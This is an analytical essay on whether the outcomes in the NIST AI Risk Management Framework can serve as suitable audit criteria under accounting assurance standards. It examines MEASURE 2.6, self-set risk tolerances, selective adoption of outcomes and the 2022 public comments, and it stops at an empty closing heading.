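# Whether an Auditor Can Test the Subcategories of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

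## The framework, and what an auditor needs from criteria

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a voluntary guide to managing risk for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use artificial intelligence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal agency for measurement and technical standards, released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023. Its core is 72 short statements, called subcategories. Each describes a result an organisation might achieve, such as that staff receive training in AI risk or that somebody monitors an AI system after it goes into use. Companies cite the framework to show that they take care, and some laws now attach consequences to following it. Both uses depend on an outsider being able to tell whether a statement is true of an organisation. Two competent assessors with the same evidence might still disagree, and even if they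 agreed, a reader might not learn much from their answer.

Congress asked for such a resource in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, according to NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). NIST worked on the text for 18 months with more than 240 organisations from industry, academia, civil society and government, according to *AI Risk Management Framework*, the overview on its resource-centre website. It held three workshops and took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. NIST wanted one document for every sector and every use of AI, so the same 72 statements have to fit a bank's credit model and a retailer's chatbot, which makes their wording more general.

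The framework's goal is trustworthy AI, and NIST divides trustworthiness into seven characteristics. A trustworthy system does its job correctly and dependably (validity and reliability), does not endanger people (safety), and withstands attacks and recovers from faults (security and resilience). Someone is responsible for it and open about it (accountability and transparency), and people can understand how it works and what its output means (explainability and interpretability). It also protects privacy and treats people fairly, which includes managing harmful bias.

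### Four functions, 72 outcomes

In NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the 72 subcategories sit under 19 categories, and the categories under four functions.

| Function | What it covers | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOVERN | Policies, roles, culture and accountability across the organisation | 6 | 19 |
| MAP | The context of a system: its purpose, its users, whom it might harm | 5 | 18 |
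| MEASURE | Testing the system and tracking its risks | 4 | 22 |
| MANAGE | Setting priorities, responding to risks, recovering from incidents | 4 | 13 |
| Total | | 19 | 72 |

The label MEASURE 2.6, for example, refers to the sixth subcategory in the second category of the MEASURE function. GOVERN has 19 of the 72 subcategories and mostly concerns the organisation as a whole. The other three functions have the remaining 53, and an organisation can apply them to each AI system separately. A full assessment of a company with ten AI systems could therefore require 19 judgements about the company and up to 530 about its systems.

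NIST also publishes the Playbook, an online companion that suggests actions for reaching each outcome. Organisations may choose and adapt these suggestions as they see fit. A company may reach an outcome without taking any of the suggested actions, or take all of them and still fall short. An assessor can use the Playbook to decide where to look, but it does not define what counts as a pass. The Generative AI Profile, which NIST released in July 2024, adds suggested actions for systems that produce text, images and other content.

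### What NIST leaves to the user

NIST did not write the AI RMF as a test. It says the actions in the core "do not constitute a checklist", and users may perform the functions in almost any order. It expects some organisations to apply all the categories and subcategories and others to choose among them. A company that says it "uses the AI RMF" may therefore be applying five subcategories or all 72, and a reader who does not know which ones learns very little from the statement.

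The organisation also sets its own risk tolerance, which is the amount of risk it is ready to bear. NIST does not prescribe a level. GOVERN 1.3 ties the amount of risk management to the organisation's tolerance, and MAP 1.5 specifies only that the organisation determine and document its tolerances. Suppose two lenders run the same credit model, which wrongly turns away 2% of good applicants. One lender has decided to accept 3%, the other 1%. An outcome that compares remaining risk with tolerance, as part of MEASURE 2.6 does, is met at the first lender but not at the second. Even if two assessors agreed about each lender, a customer who compared the results would wrongly conclude that the first lender's model is safer.

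These choices make sense for a guide whose readers range from small firms to federal agencies, and they cause problems only when someone outside the organisation wants to rely on the result.

### The revision under way

In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to revise the framework and remove its references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST's main public page for the framework, *AI Risk Management Framework*, carries a notice that version 1.0 "is being revised". The newest item on the page is an April 2026 concept note for a critical infrastructure profile, which would adapt the framework for operators of services such as power and water.

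NIST's general AI page is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017). An executive order of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", though Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, notes that existing legal definitions stay the same for now. The NIST page, last modified on 30 September 2026, still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. NIST has not published a version 2.0, although some blog posts report one, so an assessor would have to use version 1.0.

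The deletions ordered in the Action Plan would affect few of the 72 outcomes. The category GOVERN 3 and two subcategories, GOVERN 3.1 and MAP 1.2, mention diversity. None of the 72 contains the words "misinformation" or "climate change", though MEASURE 2.12 covers environmental impact and NIST may decide that the order applies to it. The deletions would not change whether an assessor can test the remaining outcomes, but NIST may make more changes than the plan requires.

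### What an auditor does

People use "AI audit" for everything from a day of interviews to a technical attack on a model. Accountants' narrower idea of an audit is useful here because their professional standards specify what must be in place before anyone may issue a conclusion. The main international standard for such work outside financial statements is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB).

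An audit has four parts: subject matter, criteria, evidence and a conclusion. Suppose a company sells hospitals a tool that ranks patients by urgency, and the company claims to meet MEASURE 2.4, which covers monitoring a system in production. The subject matter is how the company monitors the tool once hospitals rely on it. The criteria are the benchmarks for judging that monitoring, in this case the subcategory's text and anything the parties add to it. The evidence is the information the auditor gathers, such as alert logs, staff interviews and records of what happened after an alert, and both its quantity and quality matter. The conclusion is the auditor's written view, addressed to people other than the company, such as the hospitals.

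In most such work, the company evaluates itself first and the auditor checks that evaluation, though an auditor can also measure the subject matter directly. The auditor looks for misstatements, which the IAASB defines as differences between what the company reports and the appropriate evaluation of the subject matter under the criteria. If the criteria allow two appropriate evaluations, one favourable and one not, the auditor has no ground for calling the favourable one a misstatement, and more evidence will not help because the ambiguity is in the criteria.

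Professional practice suggests that AI governance is not too soft a subject for an auditor to examine. An older US standard, *Attest Engagements* (2016), from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), includes systems, processes and behaviour, such as corporate governance and human resource practices, among the permissible subjects. Accountants also do a good deal of such work. Of the S&P 500 companies that reported sustainability information in 2023, 73% obtained outside assurance over at least part of it, according to a Center for Audit Quality figure cited in Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes*. If auditors have trouble with the AI RMF, the criteria are a more likely cause than the subject.

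### Suitable criteria

Both the international and the US standards require suitable criteria for an engagement. The US rules are the AICPA's attestation standards, which carry the prefix AT-C. Section AT-C 105 sets out the concepts common to every engagement. When the standards were adopted, the Journal of Accountancy reported that this section is based on ISAE 3000. The two documents divide suitability into different attributes, with four in AT-C 105 (relevance, objectivity, measurability and completeness) and five in ISAE 3000. The examples below all concern a warehouse that claims to store vaccines properly.

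| US attribute | International attribute | What a criterion needs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Relevance | It bears on the subject and helps the reader decide something | Storage temperature affects whether a vaccine works; the colour of the refrigerator does not |
| Objectivity | Neutrality | It is free from bias | A rule that counts only the hours when the refrigerators did well favours the warehouse |
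| Measurability | Reliability | Different assessors can apply it with reasonably consistent results | "Between 2 and 8 °C" gives two inspectors the same answer; "suitably cold" may not |
| Completeness | Completeness | It omits nothing that could change the reader's decision | A rule about weekdays misses a power cut on Sunday |
| No separate attribute | Understandability | The intended reader can follow the result | "Between 2 and 8 °C" informs a pharmacist; "storage regime B" does not, unless someone explains it |

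A qualitative criterion can meet the "measurability" requirement, provided that people who apply it reach roughly the same conclusion. The international standard uses the word "reliability" for the same idea. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, explains this as whether similarly qualified practitioners would reach reasonably consistent evaluations. Neither standard sets a figure for "reasonably", such as agreement in eight cases out of ten.

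Suitability also depends on who will use the report. ICAEW points out that criteria for a report to a regulator may not suit a broader group of users. A subcategory might therefore be suitable for a report to a company's own board, which knows what the company meant by it, but not for a report to the public, who have only the subcategory's wording.

The question of testability arises before an auditor gathers any evidence. Under the IAASB rules, an auditor who finds the criteria unsuitable before accepting an engagement must first try to get them changed and, if that fails, must decline the engagement unless a law requires it. If the auditor accepts because of such a law, the report must not refer to the standard. An auditor who discovers the problem after accepting must consider withdrawing, and one who continues must issue a qualified or adverse conclusion or disclaim a conclusion.

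The intended readers must also have access to the criteria, a condition the AI RMF meets only in part. Anyone can download the 72 subcategories, but a company's risk tolerance is usually in an internal document. Where an outcome depends on that tolerance, the tolerance is part of the benchmark. If an auditor reports that "residual risk is within tolerance" but the tolerance stays confidential, readers can't tell how much risk that allows. This is easy to fix, since the company can publish the figure or the auditor can put it in the report. It is also easy to address partial use of the framework by listing the outcomes that the company chose and those it left out.

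### Examination, review and agreed-upon procedures

US accountants offer three kinds of attestation engagement and promise the reader something very different in each. GOVERN 2.2, which concerns training in AI risk, can illustrate all three.

In an examination, the accountant seeks reasonable assurance, which means doing enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. For GOVERN 2.2, the accountant might sample training records, compare the course material with what staff do, interview some of them, and look for people the programme missed. The report then gives a positive opinion that the company met the criterion in all material respects. An examination can also cover a period of time. *Defining Suitable Criteria in an Audit Engagement*, by the audit firm Linford & Co, describes one familiar kind, the "type 2" report on whether a service provider's controls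 (specific, checkable activities) operated effectively throughout a stated period.

A review gives limited assurance. The accountant mostly asks questions and makes analytical comparisons, for example between training hours and headcount, and then states a conclusion in negative form, that nothing came to the accountant's attention to suggest the claim is materially wrong. In a letter on proposed changes to the standards, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2026), Congress's audit agency, objected to a draft that would add procedures to a review, partly because readers might think they were getting more assurance than from other reviews. GAO wrote that when a review does not give enough assurance, the right response is an examination.

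In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the parties agree on a list of steps, and the accountant performs them and reports the findings without an overall conclusion. For example, the accountant might pick 40 names at random from the staff list and find that 37 have a training certificate from the past twelve months. The reader has to decide whether 37 is enough and whether the training was useful. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US listed companies. Under its standard *AT Section 201*, the accountant must expect the procedures to produce reasonably consistent findings, and only the parties who agreed to the procedures may use the report. The AICPA's own standard, AT-C 215, has since relaxed the restriction on who may use the report.

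The terms used for these reports can mislead casual readers. In the United States, examinations, reviews and agreed-upon procedures are all attestation engagements subject to AT-C 105. Under the IAASB standard, neither agreed-upon procedures nor consulting is assurance. A company could truthfully advertise an "attestation report on its use of the AI RMF" that contains a list of counts and no opinion on any outcome. A consultant who does a "gap assessment" against the framework promises even less, because no assurance standard governs the work.

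The US standards have no section specific to AI. An accountant who examined AI RMF outcomes would apply AT-C 105 and AT-C 205, the general section on examinations, and would have to judge whether the criteria are suitable without further guidance. The AICPA's Auditing Standards Board proposed a broad revision in February 2026, but its two new subject-matter sections cover sustainability. The comment period closed on 30 June with 23 responses, according to AICPA's *Summary of comments on proposed SSAEs on attest and sustainability* (2026). If the board adopts the changes, they will apply to engagements that begin on or after 15 June 2029.

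### Consistency and meaning

The question of whether an auditor can test an outcome combines two questions that can have opposite answers. The first is about consistency, or whether competent assessors with the same evidence would reach the same conclusion. The second is about meaning, or whether a reader could learn anything from that shared conclusion about the AI system's safety. In the standards' terms, consistency corresponds to measurability or reliability, and meaning corresponds mostly to relevance and completeness. The second match is loose because relevance depends on what the reader wants to decide. A buyer who only wants to know whether a supplier keeps an inventory of its AI systems can get a perfectly relevant answer that contains no information about safety. Informing readers about safety is the harder requirement to meet, and safety is the reason most outsiders take an interest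 in the framework.

Assessors can easily reach consistent findings that are meaningless. Ten assessors asked whether a company has a document called "AI safety evaluation" will all agree, even though the document may be worthless. The reader cares about whether the system is safe enough to deploy, but on that question the assessors may well give ten different answers.

One audit scheme can be far more informative than another even if its assessors agree less often. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all suppliers have a safe system. In the first scheme, assessors check only that an evaluation document exists. They always agree, and 95% of suppliers in both the safe and unsafe groups have the document and pass. A pass therefore leaves a reader's estimate of the chance that a system is safe at 50%, where it stood before the audit. In the second scheme, assessors judge the evaluation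 itself. Each passes 90% of the safe suppliers and 10% of the unsafe ones, with errors independent of one another. Two such assessors agree on only 82% of suppliers, but a pass from one of them raises the reader's estimate from 50% to 90%.

Consistency matters because a company can shop around when assessors differ. Suppose each assessor passes 80% of safe suppliers and 20% of unsafe ones, again independently. A pass from a single assessor then means an 80% chance that the supplier is safe. If suppliers can instead try up to three assessors and publish the first pass, almost every safe supplier gets one (99.2%), but so do nearly half of the unsafe ones (48.8%), and a published pass means only about a 67% chance that the supplier is safe. This drop doesn't require anyone to lie or any assessor to become less competent. It happens because assessors disagree, so an unsafe supplier that fails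 with one may pass with another. A reader who sees only the published report can't tell how many assessors the supplier tried.

Consistency seems fairly easy to test by giving the same file to several assessors and counting how often they agree. It is harder to show that an outcome is meaningful, because that takes evidence that organisations which reach it go on to have safer systems than those which do not. NIST did not claim to have shown this when it published the framework. In *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023), it left the evaluation of effectiveness, including ways to measure "bottom-line improvements" in trustworthiness, to its future work, and encouraged organisations to check periodically whether the framework had improved their ability to manage risk.

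## What the wording of the 72 subcategories lets an assessor decide

The AI RMF describes each outcome in a sentence or two, and an assessor who works from that wording alone can judge some outcomes far more conclusively than others. MAP 1.5 requires an organisation to determine and document its risk tolerances, and anyone can check whether that document exists. MEASURE 2.6 requires, among other things, that a system be "demonstrated to be safe", and two careful assessors could disagree about whether it has been, even after reading the same test reports.

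### Five kinds of outcome

The table below sorts the subcategories in NIST's official tables by what an assessor would have to establish. Each subcategory goes in the lowest row that describes any part of it, because an assessor has to establish even the hardest part. The sorting is not NIST's, and another reader could reasonably move some entries.

| What the assessor must establish | Sorting rule | Subcategories | Count |
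|---|---|---|---|
| A record exists | A document, or the written result of work done once, would be enough | GOVERN 1.5; MAP 1.4, 1.5, 2.1, 2.3, 3.1–3.5, 4.2, 5.1; MEASURE 1.1, 2.1, 2.7, 2.8, 2.10–2.13, 3.2, 4.1–4.3; MANAGE 1.1–1.4, 2.1 | 29 |
| A process operates | The organisation must keep doing something or keep a mechanism in place | GOVERN 1.2, 1.3, 1.6, 2.2, 2.3, 3.2, 4.2, 4.3, 5.1, 5.2, 6.1, 6.2; MAP 4.1, 5.2; MEASURE 1.2, 1.3, 2.4, 3.1, 3.3; MANAGE 2.2, 2.3, 3.1, 3.2, 4.1–4.3 | 26 |
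| People understand something | The text contains "understood" or "clear to" | GOVERN 1.1, 2.1; MAP 1.1, 1.3, 1.6; MANAGE 2.4 | 6 |
| A quality is reached | A document, process or group of people must be good in some respect, such as safe, diverse or sufficient | GOVERN 1.4, 1.7, 3.1, 4.1; MAP 1.2, 2.2; MEASURE 2.2 | 7 |
| A system has a property | Someone must show something about the AI system itself | MEASURE 2.3, 2.5, 2.6, 2.9 | 4 |

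Of the 72 subcategories, 55 concern records or processes. Only four require evidence about the AI system itself, so an organisation could meet the other 68 (94%) without showing that its system works.

Security, privacy and fairness all fall in the record row, so the framework does not require systems to be secure, private or fair. MEASURE 2.11 requires an organisation to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. A documented evaluation satisfies this subcategory even if it finds severe bias. If the organisation deems the risk a high priority, MANAGE 1.3 requires it to plan a response, but the listed responses include "accepting" the risk.

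NIST's second draft, from August 2022, required organisations to evaluate bias and security and examine privacy risk "regularly". In its annotated copy, the technology consultancy Avanade (2022) remarked that many of the measurements would not suit every system, since a self-driving truck has little need for regular privacy reviews. The final text drops "regularly" from all three outcomes, so a single evaluation is now enough to meet each one.

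The boundary between records and processes depends heavily on how an assessor interprets the phrase "in place", which occurs in 14 subcategories. Three of them (MAP 4.1, MANAGE 2.2 and MANAGE 2.4) add that the organisation follows or applies what is in place. The other 11 leave open whether a written policy that nobody uses would count. For example, GOVERN 6.1 requires policies and procedures for third-party risks to be in place. One assessor might accept a signed policy, while another might want to see purchases that staff checked against it. The heading of category GOVERN 1 requires policies to be "implemented effectively", and an assessor could apply that requirement to the subcategories below it, but most of the 11 belong to other categories. If "in place" means only that a document exists, nine subcategories move from the process row to the record row, which then holds 38 of the 72.

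Most outcomes in the three smaller groups also fit one of the larger ones. GOVERN 2.1 requires roles to be documented and clear to staff, so it concerns both a record and people's understanding. GOVERN 4.1 requires practices that foster a "safety-first mindset", so an assessor could assess either the practices or the mindset. MEASURE 2.6 combines a process (regular evaluation) with a property (safety). An assessor short of time may check only the easy part of such an outcome and pass all of it.

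A few placements are debatable. GOVERN 1.5 and MAP 1.4 require the organisation to define something "clearly", and MEASURE 1.1 requires it to document something "properly". A strict reader would count those adverbs as qualities and move all three out of the record row. MEASURE 2.3 and 2.9 could also be read as describing work done on a system rather than properties of the system, which would leave only two outcomes in the bottom row.

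### One outcome of each kind

The next table compares one outcome from each group with the four attributes of suitable criteria in the US attestation standards, from the perspective of a reader who wants to know whether an AI system is safe to use.

| Outcome | Relevance | Objectivity | Measurability | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEASURE 2.1: document test sets, metrics and tools | Low, though it lets others check the tests | Good | High, if the question is whether the record exists | Weak: no list of the details to record |
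| MANAGE 2.3: follow procedures when a previously unknown risk appears | Moderate | Weak: the organisation writes the procedures | Good, if such a risk has appeared | Weak: nothing on whether the response worked |
| GOVERN 2.1: document roles and make them clear to staff | Moderate | Good | Weak: no share of staff who must know | Fair |
| GOVERN 1.7: have procedures for retiring systems safely | High, when a system retires | Fair | Weak: no measure of "safely" | Fair |
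| MEASURE 2.5: demonstrate that the system is valid and reliable | High | Weak: the developer can choose the tests | Weak: no error rate or method | Fair: the organisation must document where results may not carry over |

MEASURE 2.1 is about as easy to check as any outcome in the framework, but assessors could still differ over how much detail is enough. One developer might list the names of three test sets, while another might record where the data came from, how many examples each set contains and which software version produced each score. NIST's *Measure*, the Playbook page for this function, recommends existing formats such as model cards, which are short standard descriptions of a model and its tests, but does not specify a minimum level of detail.

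MANAGE 2.3 has a different problem, which is that the assessor has no response to examine if no unknown risk came to light during the year. The wording does not specify whether the outcome then counts as met, because nobody broke a procedure, or as untested, because nobody used one. If an unknown risk did come to light, the assessor can compare the procedure with emails and incident tickets fairly mechanically. But an organisation will nearly always have followed its procedure if the procedure says only "the manager decides what to do".

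Outcomes that require people to understand something have no pass mark. Suppose an assessor of GOVERN 2.1 asks 30 employees whom they would tell about a harmful AI error, and 24 know. One assessor may think 80% is good for a large company, while another may fail the company because the six who didn't know all work on its riskiest system. MAP 1.3 is vaguer, because it requires the organisation's mission and goals for AI to be "understood" without specifying who must understand them. The second draft required nothing more. The final version adds "and documented", which at least gives the assessor something to look at, and NIST made the same addition to MAP 1.5. NIST also changed GOVERN 2.3 so that executives must take responsibility for AI risk decisions, which is conduct that can leave evidence, rather than just believe the decisions are their responsibility, as the draft required.

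GOVERN 1.7 covers procedures for shutting a system down "safely" and without increasing risks. If a bank retires an old fraud detector, some fraud that the detector would have caught will get through, so a literal-minded assessor could say that no procedure for retiring it meets the outcome. A more sensible assessor would ask whether the bank had planned a replacement. The second reading is surely closer to what NIST meant, but the assessor has to infer it.

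MEASURE 2.5 is the most useful of the five to a worried reader and one of the hardest to apply consistently. Suppose a tool for reading X-rays is right 94% of the time at the hospital where its developer trained it and 81% at another. Whether that makes it "valid and reliable" depends on where the buyer will use it, how bad the errors are and how well radiologists do on the same images. The requirement to document limits on generalisation should get the 81% figure documented, but it doesn't determine whether 81% is high enough to pass.

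From the record row downwards, these examples mostly become more relevant to safety and harder to measure. This pattern isn't inevitable, because an outcome about a system can be easy to check if somebody sets the test and the pass mark in advance, but the AI RMF almost never sets either.

### MEASURE 2.6, clause by clause

MEASURE 2.6, the framework's main outcome on safety, contains at least five separate claims in three sentences. The previous section's tool for ranking hospital patients by urgency can serve as an example.

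| Claim | What an assessor can check | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation evaluates the system regularly for the safety risks it has mapped | Dates and contents of past evaluations | How often is regular; what happens if the organisation overlooked a risk |
| The system is "demonstrated to be safe" | Test results and the reasoning drawn from them | How safe, under what conditions, and how strong the evidence must be |
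| Remaining risk does not exceed the risk tolerance | Measured risk against the stated limit | The limit itself, and how to add up different harms |
| The system can fail safely | Its behaviour in chosen failures | Which failures to try |
| Safety metrics reflect reliability, robustness, monitoring and response times | Whether a metric exists for each | What any of the metrics should show |

MEASURE 2.6 does not specify how often "regularly" is. A yearly evaluation might suit a tool that never changes but not one that the supplier updates every month. The evaluation also covers only the risks "as identified in the map function", a phrase that NIST added to eight of the MEASURE 2 outcomes after the second draft. If the company never considered that its tool might underrate children's symptoms, the evaluation does not cover that risk. An assessor could still catch the omission under MAP 1.1,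 which covers potential negative impacts, if the engagement includes that subcategory.

The second claim is the most important to a reader and the least definite. NIST's second draft took its definition of safety from a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022, under which a system should not endanger life, health, property or the environment "under defined conditions", but someone still has to define those conditions. Suppose the tool ranks one emergency in 200 too low, while nurses working without it rank one in 50 too low. One assessor may call the tool safe because it makes the hospital safer. Another may say that it endangers life because it sometimes leaves a heart attack patient in the waiting room. Both have read the evidence correctly, and more evidence would not settle their dispute. The word "demonstrated" also leaves open how much testing is enough, which is a question of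 measurement.

The third claim could be the easiest to check if the company states its tolerance as a number. If it tolerates one error in 100 and measures one in 200, it passes. But MAP 1.5 doesn't require a number, and an assessor can't compare one in 200 with a policy of "low appetite for patient harm". MANAGE 1.4 also defines negative residual risk as the sum of all unmitigated risks, which requires a common unit. The tool might leak medical records or work less well for patients who speak little English, and there is no agreed unit for comparing those harms with a missed emergency. Avanade raised a similar difficulty about setting priorities in the second draft, noting that several of the categories "cannot be measured in the same way".

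It is also unclear whether "safe" in the second claim means anything more than the third claim's requirement that the remaining risk be within tolerance. If it doesn't, the second claim adds nothing. If it does, a system could be within tolerance and still fail the second claim, and the assessor needs a standard of safety from somewhere other than the company.

An assessor can test safe failure directly. MAP 2.2 requires the company to document its system's knowledge limits, so if the tool learned only from adult patients, the assessor can enter a child's record and check whether the tool leaves it unranked and alerts a nurse. The safe-failure requirement applies "particularly" when a system operates beyond its knowledge limits, which means other failures count too. One assessor may cut the network connection while another enters contradictory vital signs, and they may get different results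 from the same tool.

The last claim concerns only what the metrics cover, so a company that measures its response time to failures satisfies that part of the claim whether it responds in four minutes or four days.

Assessors are also more likely to disagree when one outcome contains five claims. If two assessors agreed on each claim nine times in ten, independently, they would agree on all five only 59% of the time. The framework has no rule for partial success. An assessor who finds four claims met and one doubtful could report the outcome as met, mostly met or not met, and none of these results would show which claim was in doubt.

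### A limit that the organisation sets for itself

The second draft did not include the tolerance clause. Its matching outcome required a product to be demonstrably safe and able to fail "safely and gracefully". By adding the clause, NIST gave assessors a comparison they could make, but it also let the organisation set the tolerance used in that comparison.

Any level of risk passes if the tolerance is set high enough. The two lenders in the previous section got different results for the same model, but the clause can also lead to the worse of two systems passing and the better one failing. Suppose one company's patient-ranking tool misses 4% of emergencies and the company tolerates 5%. A competitor's tool misses 1%, but the competitor tolerates only 0.5%. The first company passes and the second fails. Every competent assessor would agree on both results, yet a hospital that bought the tool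 that passed would get the one that misses four times as many emergencies.

A company under commercial pressure has a reason to choose a lax tolerance, which is easier to meet, and it can do so without cheating. More blatantly, it could choose the tolerance after seeing the test results. MAP 1.5 does not require the organisation to set its tolerance before it tests the system, and NIST lets users perform the functions in any order once governance is in place. A company could measure a 4% miss rate on Monday and adopt a 5% tolerance on Tuesday. An assessor who compared the dates of the test results and the tolerance would notice, but would have no ground in the text to fail the company.

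Besides MEASURE 2.6, four other subcategories mention risk tolerance: GOVERN 1.3, MAP 1.5, MAP 3.2 and MEASURE 1.3. GOVERN 1.4 and 1.6 refer to the organisation's risk priorities, while GOVERN 6.2 and MANAGE 1.3 cover only what it deems high-risk or high-priority. In MEASURE 1.3, tolerance determines whether the organisation needs to consult users and affected communities at all, so a company with a lax tolerance may hear less from people who might have objected to it.

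Auditors can reasonably reply that they routinely test organisations against objectives the organisations set themselves. Management decides what its internal controls are for, and the auditor checks whether they work. A cloud provider promises its customers a certain level of availability, and a security auditor checks the controls behind that promise. The Institute of Internal Auditors (2022), the profession's international body, relied on much the same idea when it commented on the first draft and recommended a governance model in which independent assurance helps an organisation meet its own objectives for AI while limiting harm.

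The reply is right that a self-set benchmark can support a useful audit, but such a benchmark works best when the reader can see it and is free to go elsewhere. A cloud customer who needs 99.9% availability can see that a provider promises only 99% and choose another. Financial statements are a weaker precedent because the accounting rules come from outside the company, so management can't adopt a looser definition of profit to get a clean opinion.

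AI risk often fails the second condition even when the company publishes its tolerance. A patient doesn't choose the software that ranks her, and a rejected borrower may never learn that a model was involved. Avanade made a related point about the first draft, that because companies keep risk registers to track threats to themselves, adding AI to the register could lead them to protect their own assets and processes before users or the public. A company that sets a loose security target also risks its own money, but it may lose little by setting a loose target for harm to strangers. Publishing the tolerance therefore solves the problem for a hospital choosing a supplier, but only partly for the hospital's patients.

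Somebody else can also set the limit. NIST's first draft, from March 2022, listed industries, communities and regulators among those who might do so. An auditor can do it too. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, describe how their audit firm, Eticas, grades leaks of personal information. They graded an early version of GPT-4 using published test results. The testers had placed email addresses in the model's input and recorded how often it revealed them. It never did so when asked plainly, but it did in 51% of trials after seeing one example of such a leak and in 84% after three. On the Eticas scale, any disclosure rate of 60% or more gets the worst severity score, and the worst score among the tests determines the grade, so the model got an E, the lowest.

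No client can improve that grade by tolerating more leaks, and grades can be compared between clients. The limit is still one firm's judgement, and another audit firm could set it at 20%. Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe the severity bands as a first-pass calibration, and Eticas keeps most of its other bands private. The grade therefore depends on the auditor's tolerance instead of the company's. This is an improvement because the auditor doesn't sell the model, although the company pays the auditor's fee.

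### Choosing which outcomes to apply

NIST lets organisations choose among the subcategories, and some choices are sensible. For example, Avanade's truck doesn't need the same privacy work as a medical chatbot, and a company that only buys AI tools may have little to do under the outcomes about training models.

Selection becomes a problem when a report turns the results into a score. Suppose one company applies all 72 outcomes and meets 66 of them, or 92%. Another applies 30 and meets all 30. The second can advertise that it meets 100% of the outcomes it adopted, even if it left out everything difficult. A company that drops only the four outcomes in the bottom row of the first table can report 68 out of 68 without having shown anything about its system. Every finding might be correct, but the overall impression would still be wrong because the report is incomplete.

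A list of the omitted outcomes prevents most of the deception, but some readers will need more than a list because the outcomes depend on one another. MEASURE 2.6 refers to the risks from the MAP function and to the risk tolerance from MAP 1.5. If a company applies MEASURE 2.6 without the MAP outcomes, the assessor has to accept the company's risks and tolerance without checking them. Few hospital managers who saw MAP 1.1 on a list of exclusions would realise that omitting it weakened the safety finding.

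The framework contains part of a remedy. MEASURE 1.1 requires the organisation to document the risks and characteristics that it will not or cannot measure, and the Playbook suggests recording the justification as well. An assessor could ask for the same kind of explanation for each omitted subcategory. But MEASURE 1.1 covers risks rather than subcategories, and an organisation can choose to omit MEASURE 1.1 itself.

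Organisations also choose which AI systems to have assessed. A bank might have an auditor examine its customer-service chatbot but not its credit model, then announce that it has completed an AI RMF assessment. If the bank applied GOVERN 1.6, which covers an inventory of AI systems, and published the inventory, readers could see how many systems it had left out of the assessment.

### More specific or less: the comments of 2022

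NIST's early aim was close to what an auditor would want. Its *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021) described "measurable criteria" that would indicate trustworthiness in "meaningful, actionable, and testable ways". It also promised a voluntary, non-prescriptive catalogue of outcomes instead of one-size-fits-all requirements. These two aims conflict wherever a test needs a fixed threshold, and most commenters on the 2022 drafts favoured one over the other.

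Several commenters asked NIST for more detail. Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022), researchers affiliated with UC Berkeley, wrote in *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft* that the subcategories "need greater detail" to be practical for many users. They called the one on embedding the dimensions of trustworthy AI in policies and procedures "extremely vague and broad". It survives with modest changes as GOVERN 1.2. They also wanted "understood" in one MAP outcome to include "identified", and they asked for example risk thresholds, perhaps drawn from the draft EU AI Act. The Institute of Internal Auditors asked NIST to explain how an organisation should set "precise threshold values" for characteristics that depend on human judgement. It also wanted independent assurance to have its own subcategory.

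BSA, a trade group for software companies, compared the first draft with its own framework line by line. It recommended that senior executives take part in go/no-go decisions on high-risk systems and that organisations record why they considered a risk acceptable. The final text includes neither recommendation. MANAGE 1.1 requires a decision on whether to proceed but doesn't specify who makes it, and MANAGE 1.3 lets an organisation accept a risk without giving a reason.

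CTIA (2022), the wireless industry's trade association, argued instead that NIST should define the "what" and leave the "how" to organisations, partly because AI and the law around it were changing quickly and partly because low-risk systems need less work. It welcomed the removal of a first-draft outcome that required a system's benefits to outweigh its risks, ideally as judged by an independent party. That outcome would have been hard to apply consistently, but it didn't depend on the organisation's own risk tolerance.

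CTIA also objected to three outcomes in the second draft, and the final wording of two of them is closer to what it wanted. GOVERN 3.1 no longer requires the diverse team to include external personnel. MEASURE 1.3 had required consultation with outside experts and communities, and now requires it only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". CTIA wanted the third outcome, about explaining a model, to include the words "as appropriate", but the final version does not. NIST had been removing such hedges. The first draft contained phrases like "to the extent practicable", which would have made a fail almost impossible to justify, but none of the final 72 outcomes contains them.

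In the first draft, NIST explained that it left thresholds open because acceptable risk depends on the use, organisations differ in their priorities and resources, norms change, and experts were still debating how to set limits. It acknowledged that where those difficulties remained unresolved, a risk management framework might be "not yet readily applicable" in some contexts. It also stated that nobody should use the AI RMF "in any way to certify an AI system". However, Brown (2022), in *Public Comments on Second Draft of AI Risk Management Framework*, wrote for the AI audit firm BABL AI that the framework would set a standard which auditors and regulators could reasonably expect organisations to meet.

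NIST's case is strong on thresholds, because no single error rate could suit both a spam filter and an insulin pump. It is weaker on the kind of evidence BSA wanted. A named executive's approval, or a written reason for accepting a risk, would suit any sector and leave every organisation free to set its own limits. Two assessors could also easily agree on whether it existed. Neither would prove that a system is safe, but a written reason would show an outsider how the company arrived at its risk tolerance.

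The framework grew from 44 subcategories to 60 and then to 72 between March 2022 and January 2023, adding detail mainly by covering more topics. NIST also dropped the concept paper's idea of implementation tiers, which would have helped organisations judge whether their processes and resources were sufficient. Barrett and colleagues thought the tiers would be of little value to many users. The Institute of Internal Auditors thought the framework would in some ways miss its objectives until NIST developed either the tiers or the section on effectiveness.

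The accountants who would have to issue opinions on these outcomes seem to have taken little part in the debate. Neither NIST's *Comments on the 1st Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) nor its *Comments on the 2nd Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* lists the AICPA or any of the four largest accounting firms among the respondents. The Institute of Internal Auditors appears only in the first.

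## Test procedures written for other frameworks

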